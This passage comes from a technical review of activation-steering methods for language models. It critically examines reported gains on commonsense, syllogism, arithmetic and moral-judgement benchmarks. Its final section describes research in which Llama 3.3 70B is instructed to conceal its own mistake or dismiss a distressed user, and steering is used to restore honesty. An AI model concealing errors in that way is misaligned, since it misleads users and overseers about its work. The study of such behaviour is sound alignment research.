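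Liu and colleagues showed the models worked examples and let them write a few lines of reasoning before each answer. One CommonsenseQA question asks why a girl who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. Without steering, a model chose "kennel", reasoning that pets live there. With steering, it reasoned that she had space for only one pet and correctly chose "one choice for pet".

### Counting the questions behind USteer's gains

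Accuracy rose for every model on both CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, but some of the gains are only a few questions. The last column of the table below shows the largest number of answers that steering could have changed, whether from wrong to right or right to wrong, with the gain still equal to two standard errors. It is calculated with the formula for paired comparisons in the previous section.

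| Model | Test | Unsteered | USteer | Net questions gained | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | CommonsenseQA | 50.94% | 54.05% | 38 of 1,221 | 362 |
| | StrategyQA | 58.52% | 63.32% | 11 of 229 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CommonsenseQA | 77.72% | 79.20% | 18 of 1,221 | 80 |
| | StrategyQA | 68.56% | 70.74% | 5 of 229 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | CommonsenseQA | 84.44% | 85.26% | 10 of 1,221 | 24 |
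| | StrategyQA | 72.49% | 75.55% | 7 of 229 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | CommonsenseQA | 86.49% | 86.90% | 5 of 1,221 | 5 |
| | StrategyQA | 78.60% | 79.04% | 1 of 229 | none |

Whether Llama's gain of 38 questions is significant depends on how many answers steering corrected and how many it spoiled, which Liu and colleagues do not report. The gain would be significant if steering corrected 150 answers and spoiled 112, but not if it corrected 219 and spoiled 181. The small Llama model changes its answers easily. Over five runs with slightly random token selection (a temperature of 0.2), it gave an average of 1.5 different answers per question. Qwen 2.5 3B's gain of five questions on StrategyQA would reach two standard errors only if steering had spoiled no answers.

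Liu and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±2.8 points for Llama's scores on CommonsenseQA and ±6 points on StrategyQA, and acknowledge that these are too wide to establish significance. They calculated the intervals separately for the steered and unsteered scores, so a paired comparison might still find a reliable effect. Across the paper's four tests, two of which cover mathematics, Llama answered 80 more of the 3,023 questions correctly with steering. Chance in which questions were sampled is unlikely to explain that gain unless steering changed whether Llama was right on more than half of them.

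This calculation assumes that Liu and colleagues did not choose the settings on the same questions they used to measure accuracy. They tuned the strength for each test on "a validation set", trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. They then measured accuracy on CommonsenseQA's validation set of 1,221 questions, but they do not say whether the tuning questions were different.

In a side experiment on StrategyQA, Liu and colleagues varied which layers they steered and reported the best of the nine strengths each time. The unsteered score is the same 68.56% as in the main results, which suggests that they picked the best strength on the test questions. Even with the best strength, steering the lower layers gave only one more correct answer, and steering the middle or upper layers gave two more. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of layer, but the gains are too small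 to support that.

They also repeated the CommonsenseQA experiment with random token choice, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, the Llama model scored 50.4% (±0.5) unsteered and 53.6% (±0.4) with steering, and the gain was between 2 and 3.4 points at the other temperatures. These intervals are much narrower because all the runs used the same 1,221 questions, so a question that steering happens to suit can count as a gain in all five runs. The repeated runs show that the gain does not depend on one lucky sequence of tokens, but they don't show how large it would be on new questions.

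### When confidence misleads

USteer can help only if a model tends to be more confident when it is right, and for Llama that link is weak on these tests. Liu and colleagues measured the link as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means no link. On CommonsenseQA, the figure was 61% at the last layer and about 56% in the two layers before it. On StrategyQA, it was between 51% and 52% in all three. Yet Llama gained most on StrategyQA, by 4.8 points. Either much of that gain is chance, or steering helped in some other way, for instance by making the short chains of reasoning more consistent.

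Accuracy rose most on the questions where the model was least confident. Over the four tests, it rose by 2.6 points on all questions, 6.7 points on the least confident quarter and 14.4 points on the least confident twentieth. This is expected, because answer margins on low-confidence questions are near zero. About 50 of the 80 additional correct answers were in the least confident quarter. ITI also raised accuracy more in that quarter, by 5.1 points compared with 2.1 overall, so the pattern is not specific to steering by confidence.

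Liu and colleagues warn that USteer can do harm when a model is confident but wrong, because making the model more confident may reinforce the error. Higher confidence after steering therefore does not show that an answer has improved. This is a particular problem for commonsense questions with a tempting wrong option. If a model firmly associates pets with kennels, for example, USteer may make it more certain of the wrong answer, "kennel".

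ITI is a useful comparison because it learns from correct answers. With Llama on CommonsenseQA, it reached 54.46% accuracy, answering five more questions correctly than USteer. With Qwen 2.5 3B, it left accuracy at 77.72%. Liu and colleagues conclude that fixed directions are poorly suited to reasoning that takes several steps. The Qwen result fits that explanation but the Llama result does not, and differences this small could easily reverse on another set of questions.

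### Trained interventions

Other methods use the right answers to train the intervention itself. Like ITI, TruthX (2024) learns a fixed direction, but it applies the direction to all of the model's hidden states, not only to attention heads. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, TruthX raised Llama 3.2 1B from 50.9% to 53.1% on CommonsenseQA and Qwen 2.5 3B from 77.7% to 78.6%. It lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's score on StrategyQA by three questions and made no difference to Qwen 2.5 14B's score on CommonsenseQA.

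LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 as the low-rank form of ReFT, learns an edit that depends on the activation. It replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Each of the few rows of the matrix R is a direction, and Rh gives the activation's position along those directions. W and b compute a new position from h, and Rᵀ turns the difference between the two positions back into a full-sized vector. Training adjusts only R, W and b. Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight commonsense tasks.

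Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for LoReFT than a difference of averages, because LoReFT and fine-tuning both learn from correct answers and can pick up patterns in a test. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning alone raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on WinoGrande from 50.9% to 78.4%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, apply trained steering to diffusion language models. These do not write from left to right. They start with a reply made up entirely of blanks, predict all of the missing tokens at once, keep the most confident predictions and try the others again. At each round after the first, TraceSteer does the following:

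1. Take the complete draft from the previous round and run it through the model up to a chosen layer.
2. Let a small trained network combine the result with the current activations H to produce a steering vector ΔH for each position in the reply.
3. Let a second trained network choose a strength γ between 0 and 1 from the number of the round and the model's uncertainty in the previous one.
4. Continue with H + γΔH.

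Training uses factually correct replies and penalises large steering vectors. On TruthfulQA, the method raised the multiple-choice accuracy of LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model, from 22.1% to 43.4%, while CAA, which uses a fixed vector, reached 23.8%. This difference suggests that a fixed vector suits a changing draft poorly, but CAA had no comparable training, so adapting the vector to the draft may not explain all of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method generalises to five other benchmarks.

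### From one task to another

Steering that improves everyday inference in general should help on tests other than the one it was built from. Li and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for truthfulness by applying the directions and settings that ITI had found on TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three tests of factual knowledge. LLaMA 7B's score rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. They suggest that MMLU improved so clearly because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in form, which would mean that part of what transferred was specific to the question format.

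None of the papers on ITI, SADI, AUSteer and USteer reports the equivalent experiment for common sense, such as building an intervention on COPA and testing it on WinoGrande. Their findings about which elements were chosen give little reason to expect that such an intervention would transfer well. Feng and colleagues found that AUSteer selected very few of the same dimensions for different tasks. The best settings also differed between tasks. For one model, the search chose 16 dimensions for COPA and 2 for WinoGrande, with twice the strength for WinoGrande. Low overlap does not rule out transfer, because some tasks may share useful dimensions that fall just outside the top 100.

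USteer has no stored direction to transfer, but for each model Liu and colleagues used the same layers on all four tests. They still had to adjust the strength, which for Llama was 0.2 on CommonsenseQA, 0.1 on StrategyQA and 0.03 on one of the mathematics tests.

The best evidence of transfer in commonsense tasks is between languages. Wang and colleagues selected attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat using English COPA questions, then scaled them on translations into eight languages. Average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.5%. Selecting heads separately for each language raised it only slightly more, to 58.4%. Chinese improved from 62.8% to 70.0% and Italian from 61.2% to 67.6%. In Swahili, where the unsteered model scored 50.2%, close to chance, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

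## Experiments that steer how a model reasons

The methods in the previous section are used to find changes that make a model answer a particular test correctly. Other experiments try to change how the model reasons. Some try to make it judge arguments by their logical form alone, and others push it towards correct or more deliberate reasoning. The experiments on logical form are directly relevant to common sense because they aim to correct errors caused by everyday knowledge.

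### How plausibility interferes with logic

Language models tend to judge an argument's validity by how believable its conclusion is, which is called the content effect. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In the first, all things that have fins live in the desert and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. This argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Models often call such arguments invalid, apparently because their conclusions are false in the real world. In the second, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Models tend to accept this conclusion, which is true but does not follow from the premises, since grass needs water too.

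Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect with syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Qwen2.5 32B made most of its mistakes where logic and plausibility conflict:

| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
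| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors for validity and plausibility. In their two main models, the two vectors had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, while the validity vector's cosine with the vectors for two unrelated concepts stayed between −0.17 and 0.13. Moving an activation one unit along the validity direction therefore moves it more than half a unit along the plausibility direction. Adding the plausibility vector changed the models' verdicts on validity, and vice versa. Across ten models, those with more similar vectors had larger content effects.

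Because of this overlap, an intervention that suppresses the influence of plausibility to improve logical reasoning could lower scores on commonsense tests such as COPA and HellaSwag, which require a model to choose the plausible option.

Some models show almost no content effect. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B judged 82.0% of syllogisms correctly when logic and intuition agreed, but only 35.2% when they conflicted. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.2% and 98.4%. Steering against the content effect is therefore mainly useful for models that have it, which include many of the small models used in steering research.

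### Steering between right and wrong verdicts

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect with a fixed vector. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling logical templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They ran each model on 2,400 training examples, averaged the activations that led to correct verdicts and subtracted the average for wrong ones. They added the resulting vector at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers, with strengths from −3 to 3.

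| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Content effect, unsteered | Content effect, steered | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17% | 73.56% | 44.0 | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79% | 77.79% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27% | 85.10% | 30.8 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27% | 74.13% | 32.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00% | 83.27% | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
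| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.67% | 77.79% | 14.4 | 12.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29% | 85.29% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.85% | 89.90% | 5.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

Steering raised the score of the smallest Llama, Llama 3.2 1B, by 15 points, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B did best without steering. As the last column shows, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B did best with a negative α, which pushes the activations towards the average for wrong verdicts. This is unexpected, because adding the vector should help if it points towards better reasoning.

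Valentino and colleagues found that negative steering strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. The vector seems to act largely by making one verdict more likely. If Llama 3.2 1B output "invalid" too often, steering it towards "valid" would raise its accuracy without improving its logic, much as a vector can raise a multiple-choice score by correcting a bias towards the letter A.

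Their measure of the content effect does not rule this out. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A model that always answers "invalid" scores 50 on this measure, even though content has no effect on its answers. A model that answers "valid" whenever the conclusion is plausible also scores 50. Bertolazzi and colleagues compare plausible and implausible conclusions only among arguments of the same validity, so the first model would score 0 and the second would get the maximum.

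Another difficulty is that the researchers chose the steering strength α with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, and this ratio can rise while accuracy falls. With four worked examples in the prompt, the chosen strength lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%. The ratio also becomes very large when the content effect approaches zero. Qwen 2.5 7B's ratio rose from 16 to 94 while its accuracy rose by about one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a similar problem in a syllogism competition, where the ranking metric could penalise accurate systems too heavily when the sample was small.

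### Choosing the direction for each argument

Since the sign of α favours one verdict or the other, Valentino and colleagues next chose it separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, works as follows:

1. Store the activations of the training arguments, each with a label for valid or invalid.
2. For a new argument, find the k stored activations most similar to its own, by cosine.
3. If most of these neighbours are valid, subtract α times the steering vector. Otherwise, add it.

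Llama 3.2 3B, which had not responded to the fixed vector, improved in accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. CAST, an earlier method that compares the new activation with one average for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, reached only 81.0%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points, though both reduced the content effect.

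The vote among neighbours in step 2 already answers the question, and K-CAST then pushes the model towards that answer. A large gain therefore shows that the activations contain information about validity that the model does not use in its own verdicts, but it does not show that steering makes the model reason differently. The accuracy of the vote alone would be a better baseline than the unsteered model's accuracy, because it would show whether steering adds anything.

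### Tests outside syllogisms

Valentino and colleagues also checked whether the fixed vectors harmed other abilities. They measured perplexity on 2,000 web texts in each of three languages and accuracy on two other logic tasks. ProntoQA requires deduction from several premises. Rulebreakers tests whether a model can recognize when a formally valid inference leads to a factually unacceptable conclusion.

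| Model | Change in English perplexity | ProntoQA | Rulebreakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +2.0% | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8.6% | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4.0% | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

The researchers describe the loss in language modelling performance as minimal. That description fits Llama and Qwen better than Gemma, whose perplexity on Chinese text rose by 12%. The results on logic are mixed. Llama and Qwen improved on ProntoQA, but only to a little above the 50% expected from guessing true or false. Gemma lost ten points on ProntoQA and more than six on Rulebreakers.

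Rulebreakers is the closest of these tests to a test of common sense, because a model needs to know facts about the world to reject some of the inferences it presents. None of the three models improved on it. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the drop in Gemma's ProntoQA score suggests that steering disrupted the model in general. The experiment did not test everyday inference or factual recall.

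### Replacing content with abstract structure

Maraia and colleagues take the idea of ignoring content more literally. They pair each syllogism with an abstract version in which symbols replace the nouns, so that "all flowers need water" becomes "all X need Y". They then train small networks, called Abstractors, to convert activations for ordinary arguments into activations for abstract ones:

1. Record the last token's activation for each version of every argument, at five or six layers near the middle of the model.
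2. For each layer, train an Abstractor to take the ordinary argument's activation and predict the activation of an abstract argument with the same validity that the model judged correctly. Training also pushes the prediction away from an abstract argument of opposite validity.
3. Run a new argument through the model once, and use the Abstractors to compute a target activation â for each layer.
4. Run the argument again, and at each token t replace the activation a with (1 − αₜ)a + αₜâ. The weight αₜ is zero at the start of the argument and rises steadily to a maximum of α at the last token.

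With α = 0.5, blending a last-token activation of (2, 6) with a target of (4, 0) gives (3, 3). Halfway through the argument, αₜ is 0.25, so the same activation and target would give (2.5, 4.5). Blending removes part of the original activation, whereas adding a steering vector leaves it in place.

The main measure is bias-penalised accuracy, or BPA. The belief gap Δ is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict, and

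BPA = accuracy × (1 − Δ)

If the two groups are equal in size, a model that answers 95% of the first and 65% of the second correctly has an accuracy of 80%. Its belief gap is 0.30, so its BPA is 0.80 × (1 − 0.30), or 56%. Unlike the ratio of accuracy to content effect, BPA stays between 0 and 100%.

Steering raised average BPA across six models from 58.1% to 97.0% on English syllogisms. Mistral 7B gained the most, from 30.2% to 96.1%, and Gemma 3 12B gained the least, from 79.4% to 97.0%. The BPA gains overstate the increase in correct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's BPA rose by more than 40 points, while its ordinary accuracy rose by about 15.

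The Abstractors were trained only on English arguments, but average BPA rose from 47.8% to 85.6% in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, it rose from 52.0% to 68.4%. The method is therefore unlikely to depend on particular English words.

Prompting the models to reason step by step helped less than steering. It raised Mistral 7B's BPA only to 34.3% and Gemma 2 9B's from 51.8% to 69.9%. These results are weaker than those Bertolazzi and colleagues found with Qwen, perhaps because the models differ and the prompt here asked for concise reasoning. Fine-tuning did slightly better than steering on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but worse on Mistral.

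The Abstractors probably do more than remove content. Qwen 2.5 7B judged 83% of the abstract syllogisms correctly, but with steering it judged about 95% of the ordinary ones correctly. If steering only made the model process ordinary arguments as abstract ones, its accuracy should not have exceeded 83%. Maraia and colleagues attribute the difference to less noise in the predicted activations. Another likely reason is that training uses the correct labels, so an Abstractor can learn to recognise valid arguments and supply an activation that leads to the right verdict. Part of the gain may therefore come from a trained classifier, as with K-CAST.

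### The cost to factual knowledge

Maraia and colleagues then applied the same steering to MMMLU, a multilingual version of the academic test MMLU. They expected the method to suppress factual memory, and accuracy on factual subjects such as geography, biology and world history did fall sharply as α rose. Accuracy on formal logic often held up better, though it usually still fell.

Moderate steering had little effect on fluency. At the strengths that worked best on syllogisms, about 0.4 to 0.6, perplexity rose by at most 5%. It rose by more than 10% only at strengths of 0.8 and above. However, low perplexity does not rule out factual errors, because a sentence that names the wrong capital city can be as fluent as one that names the right one.

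This is direct evidence of a trade-off between ignoring content and using knowledge, because the researchers measured both effects with the same method on the same models. The formula for the blend also suggests how the loss occurs. At α = 0.5, the last token keeps only half of its own activation, and every earlier token after the instructions receives some of the same target. In the syllogism about dolphins, this removes information about dolphins and deserts that the task does not need, but in a geography question it could remove the information that identifies the country.

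Some of the damage may occur simply because the Abstractors were trained only on syllogisms, so their targets for a biology question could be poor. Formal logic questions are more like syllogisms, so they would be less affected even if the method did not specifically suppress facts. Blending in an unrelated activation of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from overwriting alone.

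MMMLU doesn't test common sense either. Remembering world history is different from knowing why a dropped hammer explains a broken toe. But MMMLU and COPA questions both depend on what their words refer to, and recognising the form of an argument doesn't help on COPA. An Abstractor strong enough to keep a model from using the fact that dolphins live in the sea would probably also keep it from using the fact that a dropped hammer can break a toe. An experimenter can avoid this loss by switching the steering off when a task needs knowledge. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) leaves activations unchanged and instead extracts the abstract structure of a syllogism from the input text.

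### Why the two studies report different side effects

Valentino and colleagues report minimal side effects on language modelling, while Maraia and colleagues report a sharp loss of factual accuracy on MMMLU. The findings are compatible because Valentino and colleagues did not test factual subjects. Perplexity, the only side effect that both studies measured, rose moderately in both.

The fixed vector shifts the last token towards one verdict and leaves the tokens that describe dolphins or countries unchanged, while the Abstractors change nearly every token of the question at several layers and are explicitly meant to remove content. A fixed vector might therefore do less harm to everyday knowledge, but this would need a direct comparison. Both studies used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the comparison could be made on these models by running the fixed vectors on MMMLU and both methods on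 PIQA or HellaSwag.

### Looking for a direction of correct reasoning

Steering against the content effect corrects one known error. A direction for correct reasoning in general would be more useful. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched for one in a setting they could control completely. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game, in which it combines six given numbers to reach a target and goes back when it hits a dead end.

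For example, the numbers may be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, with a target of 425. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 reaches the target. A computer can check after each step whether the target can still be reached, so the researchers knew when the model was on the right track, as well as whether its final answer was correct.

The trained model solved 71% of the problems. A linear classifier applied to its activations near the end of an attempt scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers built steering vectors from such classifiers, from differences of means, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct final answers more likely. They tested the vectors on 256 or 512 problems per setting.

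None of the vectors reliably improved the answers. In the main comparison of attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. A difference-of-means vector corrected 5 but made 4 correct answers wrong, and an optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. A classifier vector applied to all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. In an experiment with 512 problems, steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, but mainly by spoiling more of them. Heads chosen for how well they separated right from wrong answers did not consistently do better than random ones.

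These numbers are stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one. The optimised vector's net change is 0.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a true gain of two or three points remains possible. USteer's gains on commonsense questions were mostly no larger than that. But Nwadike and colleagues tried many settings and found no consistent benefit, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the failure.

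The optimised vectors failed even though the researchers trained them to make correct answers more likely. During training, the steps before the final answer stayed fixed. When the model later worked through a problem from the start, steering could also change those steps and lead it away from a solution. Reading correctness from the activations has a similar weakness. By the end of an attempt, a classifier can recognise work that has gone well without showing how to improve work that has gone badly.

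### Features that respond to the language of reasoning

Researchers have also looked for SAE features that make a model reason more deliberately. They often compare text that contains step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and pick the features that are more active on the reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspected that many such features respond to words that often appear in reasoning, such as "wait" or "let".

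Researchers took the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few words strongly associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either passages without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. That definition is strict because it requires a single feature to respond to reasoning however it is worded, and a model could spread that information over many features.

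Ma and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features, one at a time, at layer 22. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest activation on the reasoning texts, and tested the model on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students:

| Steered feature | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |
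| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

All three features lowered the GPQA score, and none raised the AIME score. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is large, though the abstract describes the changes as minimal. A score of 13.6% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model may often have failed to produce an answer that the scoring program could read.

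The experiment used a single steering strength and no random directions for comparison. The losses may come from steering too strongly, and a lower strength could have helped. Ma and colleagues regard steering as a supplementary check and warn that it provides little evidence about whether a feature represents reasoning. A feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could raise a score by prompting the model to continue, even if the feature only detects that word.

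### From mathematics and science to everyday questions

The searches for correctness directions and reasoning features test mathematics and science, so they do not show that similar steering would fail on commonsense questions. A model can go wrong at any of several steps in an arithmetic problem, but it may need only one step to choose a hammer as the cause of a broken toe. A fixed steering adjustment could be enough to bring out the right association, even if it cannot guide a long calculation. AUSteer's 20-point gain on COPA makes this plausible.

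Two cautions also apply to commonsense tests. A direction that separates right answers from wrong ones must still be shown to raise accuracy on new questions, and a feature that is active during written reasoning may be responding to its vocabulary. GPQA requires specialist knowledge that a commonsense test does not, so the size of the loss on Gemma 3 12B does not predict the effect on HellaSwag. Steering the same three features on HellaSwag and scoring the answers by log-likelihood would remove the risk of unreadable answers and show whether steering also changes which everyday event the model assigns the highest probability.

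## Experiments that steer another behaviour and then test reasoning

Researchers who steer a model to make it more honest or less biased, for example, usually test its reasoning only to check whether steering has damaged its other abilities. They choose a layer and strength that produce the target behaviour, run the steered model on one or two general benchmarks, and compare its scores with the unsteered model's.

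Researchers have checked whether steering one behaviour affects a model's other abilities for about as long as steering vectors have existed. In 2023, Turner and colleagues tested whether a steered model could still complete statements from ConceptNet, the graph of everyday concepts behind CommonsenseQA. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Both studies found little change. MMLU has since become the more common choice. Four studies from 2026 use it to check for side effects of steering moral judgement, honesty or the use of evidence, but only the one on moral judgement also tests everyday inference.

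### Moral judgement at eleven strengths

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers added details that tend to sway people, such as the good consequences of breaking the rule, the victims' suffering, or the fact that the hostages are your own family. Such details made most of the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action.

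They then steered one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to strengthen or weaken this response. For each kind of detail, they built a difference-of-means vector pointing from the plain dilemmas to the detailed versions, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the detail had more influence on the model's choice. At every token, they changed the activation h to

|h| · (h + αs) / |h + αs|

where s is the steering vector. The formula restores the original length of h, so steering changes only its direction. If h = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and α = 2, the sum is (5, 4), which rescaling turns into about (3.9, 3.1). The second number falls from 4 to 3.1, although s does not point that way at all. Rescaling can therefore weaken information unrelated to the target behaviour.

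Sauter and Schirmer tested the three vectors at every whole-number strength from −5 to 5 on MMLU, HellaSwag and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement in five parts. The table gives the accuracy on MMLU and three parts of ETHICS at some of these strengths:

| Vector | α | MMLU | Commonsense morality | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.8% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 86.8% |
| Consequences | −5 | 67.7% | 65.6% | 61.5% | 80.8% |
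| | −2 | 68.4% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 85.9% |
| | 2 | 68.8% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 86.1% |
| | 5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 81.4% |
| Emotion | −5 | 65.8% | 58.6% | 68.9% | 86.6% |
| | −2 | 68.0% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 87.3% |
| | 2 | 68.7% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 84.9% |
| | 5 | 66.9% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 78.3% |
| Relationships | −5 | 65.7% | 69.4% | 68.3% | 86.9% |
| | −2 | 67.8% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 87.4% |
| | 2 | 68.5% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 86.8% |
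| | 5 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 87.4% |

MMLU accuracy fell by up to 3.1 points at both ends of the range, which suggests that strong steering in either direction disrupts the model. HellaSwag accuracy also fell at the extremes, but with the vectors for consequences and emotion it was highest at a non-zero strength, by at most one point. Sauter and Schirmer take this as a sign that light steering need not harm linguistic coherence.

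The HellaSwag gains are weak evidence of better commonsense reasoning. Each gain is the best result from ten non-zero steering strengths. A half-point gain is about 50 questions, which would reach two standard errors only if steering changed no more than about 625 answers. Some of the gain could also come from a change in how the model judges the endings regardless of context.

Sauter and Schirmer report that steering lowers accuracy by one to three points across the benchmarks. That is accurate for MMLU, but the ETHICS average fell by 4.0 points with the consequences vector at −5. This average understates the change because it includes deontology and justice, two of the five parts, where accuracy stayed at exactly 49.7% and 50.1% at every strength. The model was probably giving nearly the same answer to every question in those two parts, so steering could hardly lower its accuracy. The other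 three parts fell by an average of 6.6 points. The largest single drop was 12.2 points, on commonsense morality with the emotion vector at −5.

Cancelling the effect of the added details usually takes less steering than that. According to the lines Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results, the average effect disappears at a strength of about −1 for emotion, −3.4 for relationships and −4 for consequences. At the nearest strengths they tested, MMLU accuracy was only 0.5, 1.5 and 0.7 points below the baseline.

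### Moral judgement is different from everyday inference

The commonsense part of ETHICS asks whether an action is morally wrong. Two people can agree on all the facts of the hostage dilemma, including what will happen if the leader dies, and still disagree about whether to kill him. So a model that changes its answer has not necessarily misunderstood the situation. On PIQA, by contrast, a model that chooses the answer with a solid seal over the end of a vacuum cleaner is wrong about how air moves.

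The results for commonsense morality look more like a change of moral standard than a loss of knowledge. The emotion vector lowered accuracy to 58.6% at a steering strength of −5 and raised it to 72.0% at 5. If steering had damaged the model's knowledge of everyday life, accuracy should have fallen at both ends of the range, as it did on MMLU. All three vectors gave their highest accuracy at a positive strength, with gains of 0.5 to 1.4 points. Sauter and Schirmer describe these gains as an improvement in commonsense moral judgement, which is different from an improvement in commonsense reasoning.

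All three vectors may push the model towards breaking rules in general, rather than only changing how it responds to context. Adding the consequences vector to a plain dilemma made the rule-breaking action about 2.5 points more likely per unit of strength, compared with 2.2 points when the dilemma already mentioned the consequences. The other two vectors showed the same pattern.

Part of the MMLU loss may have the same cause. With the emotion vector at −5, accuracy fell by 4 points in the humanities and 2 points in the social sciences. MMLU's humanities section includes questions on moral disputes and moral scenarios, where a change in moral judgement can count as an error. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks meant to test everyday inference. The results are for a single model.

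### Honesty steering and neutral text

The side effects of honesty steering depended heavily on the method in Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to conceal a mistake it had made, or to be dismissive of a distressed user, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. For each trait, a linear classifier gave them a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m between good and bad examples. The position of a token along that direction is ρ = h · v. They compared three methods:

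- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Steering to a target changes only tokens with ρ below m. It replaces h with h + (s − ρ)v, which moves all of them to the same position s on the good side. This target is the average position of the good examples plus α standard deviations.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens below m, but replaces h with h + 2α(m − ρ)v, so tokens near the boundary move less.

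Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the honest examples average 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At α = 36, the strength the researchers chose for honesty, the target is 8.6. A token at 1.9 is just below the boundary, but steering it to the target moves it by 6.7. Mirror steering at its chosen strength of 4 moves the same token by 0.8.

The trait scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from another language model acting as a judge:

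| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| To a target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

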